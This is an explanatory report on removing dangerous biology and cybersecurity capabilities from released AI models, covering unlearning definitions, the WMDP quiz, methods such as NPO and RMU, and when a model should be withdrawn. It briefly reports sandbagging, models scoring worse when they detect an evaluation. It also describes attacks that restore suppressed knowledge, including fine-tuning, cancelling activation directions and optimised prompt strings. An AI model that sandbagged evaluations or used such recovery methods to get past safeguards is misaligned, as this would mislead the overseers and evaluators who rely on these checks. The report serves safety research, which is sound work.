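# Removing Harmful Capabilities from Released AI Models, and When a Model Should Be Withdrawn

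## Background: what a developer can do about a dangerous capability after release

An AI model has a harmful capability if it can help a person cause serious damage, such as by making a pathogen more dangerous or breaking into a power company's network. Developers look for these capabilities before they release a model, but some turn up only after the public has access. The developer can then try to remove the capability from the model, block its use, or stop supplying the model. Stopping supply is a loss for every user, including the great majority who never wanted the harmful capability, and the better the first two options work, the less often anyone has to consider it.

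### Where a capability comes from

The models this report covers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set those strengths are the model's weights, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. Anyone with the file of weights can run the model and alter it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes how training sets a model's weights in two main stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text and computer code and has it predict each next word. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make a better one more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. To predict the next line of a virology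 paper well, the network has to learn a good deal of virology, even though nobody set out to teach it the subject. The same is true of methods of attacking software.

The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen material. The developer may supply examples of good answers, or reward some answers and penalise others. Fine-tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and it can improve the model's skill in a particular field. Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests at this stage. Afterwards they usually add other software, such as a chat window, a web search tool and "scaffolding", code that lets the model plan and carry out a task in many steps.

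An engineer can remove a feature from ordinary software by deleting the lines of code responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a neural network represents information across its units in a highly distributed way, and researchers often cannot isolate the part that produces a given behaviour. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares a pretrained model to a glass of water in which general knowledge, coloured green, and hazardous knowledge, coloured red, have already mixed. The weights that produce a good exam answer about how a virus replicates also help someone who wants to misuse the virus. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds that even if a developer deleted some hazardous knowledge, the model might rebuild the skill by combining harmless knowledge that it kept.

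There is an exception when a developer deliberately arranges for hazardous knowledge to collect in a part of the network made for removal. Jin and colleagues add such a part to a finished model and then cut it off, while *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to build one in during pretraining, so far only for very small models.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do when someone makes a serious effort to get it to, while a propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system's skill at finding the most productive assignment is a capability. A tendency to give certain jobs to people of one sex is a propensity, and it may make the assignments worse even though the system could have produced the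 best one. The paper also notes that more of a capability makes success at a task more likely, whereas a propensity can lead to failure if it is either too weak or too strong. In a choice between gambles, for example, extreme caution can do as badly as recklessness.

Refusing dangerous requests seems to be a propensity of this kind. A model should refuse often enough that it doesn't help a poisoner, but not so often that it is useless to a toxicologist. Fine-tuning a model to decline questions about nerve agents changes what it tends to do, but may leave all the chemistry in the weights. Someone may still get the answer by rewording the question cleverly or training the model a little further. Researchers call such efforts elicitation.

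*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence (having a capability) and performance (showing it). One expert-level answer is strong evidence of competence, but a poor answer or a refusal is weak evidence that the competence is missing, because the tester may not have found the right approach. It is therefore much easier to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

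### Hosted and open-weight models

A developer's options after release depend on who holds the weights. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer has chosen, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet without access to the weights. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download.

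The developer of a hosted model can replace it overnight for everyone, watch for signs of misuse and close accounts. The distinction between hosted and downloadable models is not entirely sharp, because some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an online interface. Those customers never see the weights, but they gain some of a downloader's control over the model's behaviour.

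A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of this control. A website that hosts the model can take the file down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can still run it and share it. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Users can also remove filters and train the model not to refuse. The developer of a hosted model could lose control in the same way if someone stole the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case up to December 2025.

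### Why the danger comes to light late

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for how AI companies should respond to incidents, gives two reasons why a developer might release a model without finding a dangerous capability. Tests before release miss some dangers, and others do not exist until somebody finds a way to get more out of a model already in use.

Testers work through a limited set of tasks, and nobody can foresee everything the public will try. Some dangerous skills are hard to test because a realistic test would mean doing part of the dangerous work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that researchers have observed models performing worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which is called sandbagging.

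After release, far more people look for ways around a model's safeguards, and some find methods the developer did not. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a recent case. Anthropic, an American AI company, released its hosted model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Within three days, the US government knew of a report in which Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic judged the bypass minor, but the government ordered it to restrict foreign nationals' access to the model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

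The second reason, which applies however careful the testing was, is that better tools, scaffolding and prompts can let an old model do new things without any change to its weights. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on user requests without retraining its model. Users had already been building autonomous agents on the model, but the agents kept stalling a few minutes into each hour. The higher limit makes them practical, an industry grows up around them, and before long someone is using them to destabilise a small country's government. The World Internet Conference describes the same tendency, saying that capability gains come increasingly from systems that combine models with tools and working environments, and that risks arise in the combination. Test results therefore go out of date, because they show only what the model could do with the tools and know-how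 the testers had.

### A running example, and the responses open to the developer

Suppose a company offers a hosted, general-purpose model, and its tests before release found sound textbook knowledge of biology but nothing dangerous. Five months later, a group of outside biologists connects the model to a search tool for scientific papers and to software for planning laboratory work. They find that with these tools it can guide a person with modest training through work on a dangerous pathogen that used to require a specialist. By then the model has millions of users, including hospitals and drug companies, and nearly all of them use it for harmless purposes. The weights have never left the company's control.

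The example is invented, but the capability is realistic. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 can outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic knew enough to block almost all biology requests at launch, and it still sends the riskier ones to a weaker model. The company in the example discovers the capability after people have already started using the model in their work.

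It has five kinds of response, listed here roughly from the mildest to the most severe for its users.

| Response | What the company does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | Detects and blocks requests for the dangerous help | Access to one capability |
| Unlearn | Edits the trained model so that it loses the dangerous knowledge and keeps the rest | The weights |
| Retrain | Trains a new model without the dangerous material | The weights, from the beginning |
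| Restrict access | Limits who may use the model, how much, or for what | Access to the model |
| Withdraw | Stops offering the model | The supply |

The order would be different if it were based on the company's costs. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, though users might hardly notice the replacement. Switching a model off is technically simple, but users would notice at once. Refusal training also fits the table badly. It alters the weights but belongs with the safeguards because it leaves the capability in place.

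O'Brien and colleagues divide the restrictions more finely. A company can block particular users, cap the number of requests, switch off features such as web browsing or customer fine-tuning, and forbid high-stakes uses. Shutdown also has degrees. The company may take the model off the market, cut the power to the machines that run it, destroy the model, or keep it offline until an independent review approves its return. A company can combine these measures, so the one in the example could cut off the general public and keep serving hospitals that it has checked. As O'Brien and colleagues say, all of these measures assume that the model is hosted. The restrictions are largely unenforceable for a model that anyone can download.

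Where the possible harm is widespread and hard to undo, the World Internet Conference wants developers to keep the option of rollback, a return to an earlier version. Rollback is less disruptive than a full withdrawal because customers keep some service. It helps only if the earlier version lacks the dangerous capability, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a company unsure whether it does may have to withdraw older versions too. They also warn that a shutdown could break applications built on the model, lead to deaths in some industries, and cause a cautious company to lose its customers to a less cautious one. These risks give a company good reason to hope for a fix that leaves the model in service.

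Whether such a fix exists is less clear than it looks in the table. O'Brien and colleagues list removing dangerous capabilities as one of several feature restrictions, alongside filtering outputs. In a footnote, they add that a standard form of fine-tuning, which rewards answers that human reviewers prefer, steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not directly remove any capability. A capability has been removed if restoring it takes about as much effort as teaching it from scratch. If it no longer shows but can be restored with little effort, it is merely suppressed.

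The biologists' report raises four questions for the company. Can it remove the capability and still have a model that a hospital would want to use? How could the company, or anyone outside it, confirm the removal, given that a failed attempt to draw out the dangerous help is weak evidence that the capability is gone? If removal fails or nobody can confirm it, would blocking be enough to stop determined people for as long as the model is on offer? If blocking is not enough and the company wants to keep selling the model, who may order it to restrict or withdraw the model, and on what conditions? If the company had published the weights, blocking, restricting or withdrawing the model would come too late for copies already downloaded.

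## What counts as removing a capability

Researchers worked out what it would mean to remove something from a model years before people worried that a model might help someone make a weapon, and they were thinking mostly about personal data. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) introduced the term "machine unlearning" for reversing the effects of a piece of training data on a model. Deleting the data isn't enough, because its effects remain in whatever a company has already computed from it. For example, a member of Cao and Yang's laboratory lent a laptop to a friend, who searched for a television quiz show. News about the show kept arriving on the owner's phone even after the owner deleted the search. Cao and Yang wanted systems to run, after a deletion, as if the data had never existed.

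The obvious way to do this is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch, but this is slow. Retraining one malware detector took more than a day, and Cao and Yang found a shortcut that achieved the same result in under a second. The shortcut works only for learning methods that can be expressed as a few sums over the data, and nobody has an efficient version for deep neural networks.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, gave a strict definition that covers neural networks too. Training involves chance, since the computer shuffles the data, and two runs on identical data end with different weights. It would therefore make no sense to demand that unlearning produce the same weights as retraining. What they demand is that every possible model be exactly as likely to come out of one procedure as out of the other. If D is the training data and F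 is the forget set, the part to delete, then

distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(D without F)

This is exact unlearning. It is rarely attainable for large models, so most researchers settle for approximate unlearning, in which the two distributions only have to be close. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how loosely their colleagues use the word "unlearning", set out a common version. For any set S of possible models,

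Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) turns a similar idea into a game borrowed from cryptography, in which an adversary tries to tell the unlearned model from a control model.

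### Why the definition does not fit a skill

The company with the hosted biology model can't point to specific data to delete, the way a patient can point to a medical record. Its model learned the dangerous skill from textbooks, journal articles and general practice in reasoning, and most of that material is harmless.

A developer can sometimes find harmful information in the training data and remove it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the smallpox virus's molecular structure. But it also notes that a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and few people would want a model without high-school chemistry. As Yoon and colleagues say of bomb-making, somebody has to decide whether the model should lose only the step-by-step instructions or much of the surrounding chemistry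 too. Examining the training data can't settle that policy question.

Suppose the company picks a forget set anyway, say 500 papers on enhancing pathogens, and retrains the model without them. By the data-protection definition, this is perfect unlearning of the 500 papers, even though the new model may be as dangerous as the old one if reviews and textbooks cover the same material. Yoon and colleagues accept this, and think a correctly unlearned model should still be able to answer from whatever remains in the data.

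The definition can also require removing too much. If the 500 papers also made the model better at designing vaccines, that improvement has to go too. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model. If this makes the trained model better at mathematics in general, true unlearning would have to remove that improvement, even though it harms nobody. They would like to reserve the word "unlearning" for the deletion of specified data and use other words, such as suppression or editing, for everything else. Safety researchers mostly haven't followed them. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses "forget set" to mean examples that show the unwanted skill, whether or not the model ever trained on them.

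One definition, from Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), doesn't require a list of documents, but it covers only single facts. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the correct answer, or 1949. If a developer has really removed the answer, the same procedure would have produced the same weights, apart from chance, in a world where the answer was 1949. In information theory terms, the weights and the answer have zero mutual information. Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess from other knowledge. This excludes most of what the company is worried about, because much of a virologist's skill lies in working things out from other knowledge.

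### A definition based on cost

The data-protection definition does contain one idea worth keeping, the comparison with a model that never had the thing in question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind, applies that comparison to skills and measures removal by the resources needed to restore a skill.

This can be made precise. Let A(θ, b) be the best score on the hazardous task that anyone can get from model θ by spending at most b on elicitation. The spending can go on clever prompts, search tools, further training or anything else that works. Call the edited model E and the model that never learned the material N, and allow a small margin m for noise in the scores. The capability is removed up to budget B if

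A(E, b) ≤ A(N, b) + m for every b from 0 to B

In this invented example, the task is a test marked out of 100, the margin is 5 points, and the budget is measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one of the chips used to train AI models.

| Spent on elicitation (GPU-hours) | Original model | Edited model | Model that never learned the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 82 | 80 | 8 |
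| 100 | 83 | 82 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 84 | 84 | 80 |

Before any further training, the edited model scores within the margin of the model that never learned the capability. After 10 GPU-hours it is back to the original score of 80, which the other model needs 1,000 GPU-hours to reach, so the developer has suppressed the capability rather than removed it. The two models are within the margin again at 1,000 GPU-hours, because enough training will teach the skill to either of them. A tester who looked only at the top row or only at the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the capability was gone, so the inequality has to hold at every budget up to B.

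A different edit might keep the model level with the ignorant one up to 300 GPU-hours, after which the edited model does better. That capability is removed only up to a budget of 300 GPU-hours. How large B should be depends on which attackers the developer is worried about, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats the right amount of elicitation as an open question. A cautious developer could put in more effort than any attacker would, but Google DeepMind's researchers think this is probably excessive. They also cite a case in which tools and step-by-step reasoning raised a model's results on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times. A tester's best result is therefore only a lower limit on A, which is never known exactly.

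The definition also doesn't cover whether 1,000 GPU-hours is a lot. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, restoring the suppressed skill costs $30, while teaching it from scratch costs $3,000, which many people can afford. Even complete removal therefore protects the public only to the extent that the skill is hard to teach from scratch.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues illustrates the difference between the first two rows of the table. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model no longer knew Korean. Yet when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned much faster than the English-only one. A third model, which started from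 random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, was about as slow as the English-only model, so the head start must have come from the bilingual model's old weights. The researchers found the same pattern when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division. These were toy models, and the language models had only 100 million weights, but the results show that a model can behave as if it never learned something without having lost it.

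### Hard cases

A model might refuse every question about enhancing a virus but pick the right answers when a tester sets the same questions as a multiple-choice quiz. The capability is still there, because A is the best score by any route and changing the format takes almost no effort. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a way to build something close to this on purpose. The model learns both to refuse a hazardous question and to predict its answer. The aim is a model that refuses dangerous questions and still helps with closely related harmless ones. This may turn out to be a good safeguard, but it doesn't try to remove the capability.

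Quizzes can also make removal look more complete than it is. The usual quiz in this field is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Yoon and colleagues point out that a low WMDP score after unlearning is evidence only of suppression, because the test doesn't compare the model with a retrained one. Blanket refusal can even push a model's score below that of a model that never learned the material.

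A harder case is a model that has lost the facts but can use them when somebody supplies them. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call restoring knowledge this way "ununlearning". They imagine a developer who makes a model forget tigers. The model still has the ideas of a cat, of stripes and of being big, because it needs them for other animals, including zebras. A user can then restore the concept in one sentence by explaining that a tiger is a big striped cat. Similarly, they describe a model that doesn't know what the word "bomb" means but knows plenty of chemistry. When a user describes a substance with the right properties, the model works out a recipe.

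The model in both stories has passed the cost test. A model trained without any mention of tigers would understand the sentence just as well, so the edited model has no advantage over it. Shumailov and colleagues argue that no unlearning method can do better than never having learned the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found experimental support for the worry. They trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The models lacked the knowledge but could still use it when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

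This is a problem for the company with the biology model, because the outside biologists got their results by connecting the model to a search tool for scientific papers. If the dangerous details came from the papers, and the model read them and planned the laboratory work, then deleting virology from the weights might achieve very little. The effort of finding the papers does count toward the budget b. That effort could be enormous for a secret protocol, but a published one can be found with a search.

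Barez and colleagues point out that a model that has lost the hazardous material might rebuild it from ordinary biology, and that a model that has lost one route to a harmful substance might propose another, using different starting materials. Whether this counts against removal depends on the comparison model, N. If N never saw the 500 papers but kept the rest of biology, it can probably do the same reconstruction, and the edited model passes. If N learned no biology beyond the school curriculum, the edited model fails. Someone still has to decide what N doesn't know, which is much the same problem as deciding what to put in the forget set. The cost definition makes that choice visible but no easier, and anyone who claims to have removed a capability should have to state what they chose.

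Cybersecurity is the extreme case. Attacking a program means reading code, finding its flaws and writing code that exploits them. A model trained on ordinary programming learns to do nearly all of this without seeing any hacking manuals. If N is a model that never learned to program, hardly any customer of a general-purpose model would accept a product edited to match it. If N has learned to program, the company could truthfully say it had removed the model's hacking skill even though the model could still break into other people's software.

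### Whether dual-use skills can be separated

Bogen and colleagues generalise from cases like these. Their main claim is that removing information from a model does not guarantee what the model will or won't produce, because a generative model is useful precisely for going beyond its training data. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. Its training data included no unlicensed copyrighted drawings of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because it learned from people's personal photographs of the character.

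Bogen and colleagues add that controlling a model's outputs doesn't control what people do with them. A user may already have a recipe for a toxic molecule and need help with one confusing step. The explanation of that step could be harmless on its own, and any chemistry teacher might give it. It becomes dangerous because of what the user already knows, which no edit to the model's weights can change. They remark that a toaster can't design a bioweapon but can't do much besides make toast, and they conclude that policymakers should stop hoping for models that can do "everything but X".

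This is a convincing argument against guarantees, but it does not show that every attempt to separate a harmful skill from related useful ones must fail. Some critics of unlearning do make that stronger claim. They point out, correctly, that writing secure code requires understanding how attacks work, and that treating a patient requires knowing what would harm them. But two skills can share most of their foundations and still differ in some part that a developer could remove.

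How far an edit can separate harmful requests from harmless ones is partly an empirical question. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, accepts that harmful and harmless requests in dual-use fields have similar representations inside a model, especially in its earlier layers. The method looks for the directions of internal activity that harmless requests use and confines the edit to the remaining directions. In the later layers that Ronchetti edited, 95 per cent of the harmless activity took up only about 8 per cent of the available dimensions on average, which left room for the edit.

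The edits did little damage but removed only a little of the capability. One version kept at least 99.6 per cent accuracy on matched harmless questions. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, it lowered one model's score from 41.1 to 39.1 per cent and another's from 38.4 to 31.5. Guessing would earn 25 per cent, so the first model lost about an eighth of its score above chance and the second lost about half. Both models are small and weren't very good at the task before the edits. The results count against the claim that separation is impossible in principle, but they give little reason to expect a clean separation in a leading model, which is far better at both attacking and writing software.

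The objection is therefore stronger in some fields than in others. It is weak against removing a particular genome sequence, which few honest users will miss. It is very strong in cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker may be looking for the same flaw. Most of biology falls in between. A developer can reduce the loss by keeping two versions of the model, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests, and giving only vetted users the unedited one. The hospital could then still use the model for virology, but the developer would have to store and guard the dangerous version.

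### What it is worth to raise the cost

Full removal may be too strict a standard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that researchers dispute whether any existing method removes knowledge from the weights, but it still counts partial progress as useful, since making a capability harder to restore reduces the risk. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) makes a suitably limited claim for its editing method, which is that the edit delays a capability's return when an attacker trains the model further. The gap between the edited model and the original narrows as training continues, and the paper does not claim irreversible deletion.

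How much a delay helps depends on who holds the weights. The edited model discussed earlier recovers its skill after 10 GPU-hours of training, but customers can't do that training if the model is hosted and they can't fine-tune it. They can only write prompts and attach tools, and the suppression might hold up well against them. Even Yoon and colleagues, who are strict about terminology, agree that keeping a model from answering is often enough when the aim is only to control its outputs. The company would still have to worry about users pasting in documents and about theft of the weights.

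The same edit is much less useful for an open-weight model. It would stop people who can't fine-tune a model or won't make the effort. But only one person has to spend the $30, because that person can then publish the restored weights for everyone else to use for free.

Bogen and colleagues propose that judges and regulators ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, without expecting perfect results. That standard seems right for copyright and privacy, since a model that occasionally reproduces a copyrighted character does limited damage each time. It is harder to accept for pathogens, where a single success could be catastrophic. Raising the cost of obtaining the capability still helps if most people who would misuse it can't afford it, but a developer who relies on this needs some idea of how much those people can spend.

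## Unlearning: editing a trained model

An unlearning method gives a finished model a little more training to try to make it worse at one subject without affecting anything else. This costs far less than building a new model. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) describes a method that edits a model with billions of weights in 5 to 20 minutes on a single chip. The company with the biology model could easily afford to try it, but would first need a way to test the model's ability in dangerous biology, preferably without producing a test that could serve as a guide to the subject.

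### The WMDP questions

Most researchers use WMDP, the multiple-choice quiz introduced earlier. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) published the quiz's 3,668 questions, which academics and technical consultants wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

| Subject | Questions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | Virology, past biological weapons, the engineering of viruses, and access to pathogens |
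| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | The stages of an attack, from scouting a target to keeping control of it |
| Chemistry | 408 | Obtaining, making, purifying and using chemical weapons, and avoiding detection |

More than 1,200 of the cybersecurity questions are about finding software flaws and preparing to exploit them, which Li and colleagues consider the hardest part of most attacks.

Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent. Testers usually compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, and count the most likely letter as its answer, rather than letting it write a reply. Even a model that would refuse the question in conversation therefore gets a score. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 82.2 per cent in biology and 55.3 per cent in cybersecurity.

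Anyone can download the questions, so Li and colleagues avoided very dangerous knowledge and asked about knowledge close to it, such as its components or earlier steps towards it. They assumed that a model without this nearby knowledge would also lack the dangerous knowledge. They tested this assumption in biology with 122 questions they had held back as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, scored about as well on these questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

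This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous facts, but weaker evidence about the company's model, whose dangerous skill is guiding someone through laboratory work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score well and still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps needed to make a weapon.

### Gradient ascent

In ordinary training, the model assigns a probability, p, to the next word in a text. Its error, or loss, is −log p. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, instead adjusts the weights to make the loss larger on the forget set, so that the hazardous text becomes less likely. This is meant to undo the original learning.

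Unfortunately, the loss has no upper limit. It is 0.7 when p is 1/2, 4.6 when p is 1/100 and 9.2 when p is 1/10,000, so training can keep raising it long after the model has stopped producing the text.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how gradient ascent affects a model. In a simple classifier, each training example changes the score of the correct answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. In ordinary training, these changes shrink as the model improves, because p approaches 1. Gradient ascent lowers p instead, so the changes are near their largest once the model has already lost the answer, and further training keeps altering the weights without removing anything more.

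Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. They demonstrated it on TOFU, an exercise in which a model learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. When they used gradient ascent alone to remove ten authors, the model briefly resembled one that had never read those ten biographies. But its performance on everything else soon fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish, whereas a model that had never read the biographies could still write English.

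Most researchers therefore add a second term to the loss, which rewards the model for doing well on the retain set or for staying close to its original behaviour. This helps, but not always enough. When Li and colleagues tried one such combination on Zephyr-7B, the model's WMDP biology score fell by 4.2 points, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 general subjects, fell by 13.4. Its conversation rating dropped from 7.33 to 1.00. The model still had most of its hazardous knowledge, and a company would have no reason to release it.

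### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues fixed the runaway push by making it fade as the hazardous text becomes unlikely. They started from direct preference optimisation, a common way to train assistants on pairs of answers where a person preferred one to the other. Someone removing hazardous knowledge has plenty of answers to reject but may have no particular answer to replace them with, so they kept only the part of the formula that deals with rejected answers. They called the method negative preference optimisation (NPO).

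Let r be the probability that the model now gives to a hazardous text, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. NPO minimises

(2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β) over the forget set

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Differentiating this gives the same push as gradient ascent, multiplied by

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and the multiplier are both 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. If β is 1, the multiplier falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as likely as it was, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. By then, each update changes the model very little. As β approaches zero, the multiplier stays close to 1 for longer and the method becomes gradient ascent.

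Zhang and colleagues proved that a model drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly under NPO. They made a model forget half of the authors in the TOFU benchmark, whereas earlier methods struggled to remove a tenth.

However, TOFU may be too easy a test. The model learns the invented biographies in a separate round of fine-tuning, while a real model learns virology during pretraining along with everything else. Sondej and colleagues avoid such tests because they may exaggerate how well unlearning holds up. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested NPO on real hazardous biology. NPO lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP score from 64.4 to 29.5 per cent, not far above guessing, but also lowered its MMLU score from 58.1 to 52.1.

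### RMU

Gradient ascent and NPO both change the probabilities of words. Li and colleagues instead developed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which targets the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next layer. RMU corrupts the activations when the text is hazardous and preserves them otherwise.

The method uses two losses, both measured at one chosen layer:

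forget loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the words in the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the words in the retain set

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here h stands for the activations of the model being edited, and h₀ for those of the original model on the same word. The developer picks the direction u at random once and then keeps it fixed. The number c sets how far the activations should move in that direction, and α sets how much weight goes to preserving the activations on harmless text. The double bars mean the distance between two lists of numbers.

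Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are originally (1, 2) for some hazardous word. If c is 300 and u is (0.6, 0.8), RMU pushes them towards (180, 240). The later layers have never received activations like these and can't process them properly. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the hazardous activations as scrambled.

The direction in which the activations are steered doesn't seem to matter much. In an earlier version, Li and colleagues steered them towards those of a novice in the subject. They later found that the benefit came from making the activations larger, and that a random direction worked just as well.

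RMU did much better than the older methods. The table gives percentages of correct answers before and after the edit.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
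| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Unlearning severely damaged performance in the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous material, though the average still looks excellent because most of the 57 subjects have nothing to do with viruses or hacking. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B could do no better than guess at introductory virology. A hospital that used the company's model for infectious disease would notice this at once, and hospitals are the kind of customer the company most wants to keep.

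Part of the problem was the retain set. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text because RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. With more closely related text, the model tended to relearn the material being removed. But with only general Wikipedia text, the model wasn't specifically trained to keep its knowledge of ordinary virology. They didn't apply unlearning to chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

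They also looked for signs that the knowledge had survived. Simple classifiers trained to read the right answers from the model's activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks got past the original Yi-34B's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, but extracted only gibberish from the edited model after 2,500 steps. The jailbreak test used just two questions, one from biology and one from cybersecurity.

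But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned an edited 7-billion-weight model on the cybersecurity forget set, its performance returned. They concluded that RMU does not reduce the risks from open-weight models, and said it may hide knowledge more than remove it because it changes only three layers. They defended RMU as a method for hosted models. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model can apply RMU to each customer's version just before deploying it.

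### How the knowledge came back

That experiment left some doubt, because the forget set contains hazardous material and a model that trains on it might be learning the subject again from scratch. To show that the knowledge had been in the weights all along, researchers had to recover it without supplying it.

Łucki and colleagues did this later in 2024. They compared RMU and NPO with ordinary refusal training on Zephyr-7B, reasoning that unlearning, if it removes knowledge, should resist attacks better than a method that only teaches a model to decline. Most of their attacks left the weights unchanged or deleted some of them, so those attacks couldn't have taught the model anything. The fine-tuning attack in the table below used ten harmless examples from a retain set that covers subjects such as general biology. Before any of these protections were added, the model answered 64.4 per cent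 of the WMDP biology questions correctly.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Cancelling certain directions in the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Adding an optimised string to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Reading answers from earlier layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |

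The ten examples restored 92 per cent of what RMU had removed, 66 per cent of what NPO had removed and 80 per cent of what refusal training had hidden. They lowered the model's MMLU score by less than two points. A thousand harmless examples restored everything, whichever method had been used.

Ten harmless examples can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions about hazardous biology. Most of those answers must have been in the weights already, so unlearning had suppressed them rather than removed them. Cancelling directions in the activations gives stronger evidence, because it changed no weights and still brought the RMU model back to slightly above its original score.

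Four of the five attacks also recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from the refusal-trained model. RMU did better only when the researchers tried to read answers from earlier layers, a test similar to the one Li and colleagues had run with their classifiers. NPO resisted most of the attacks better than RMU did, but it had already lowered the model's general-knowledge score by six points.

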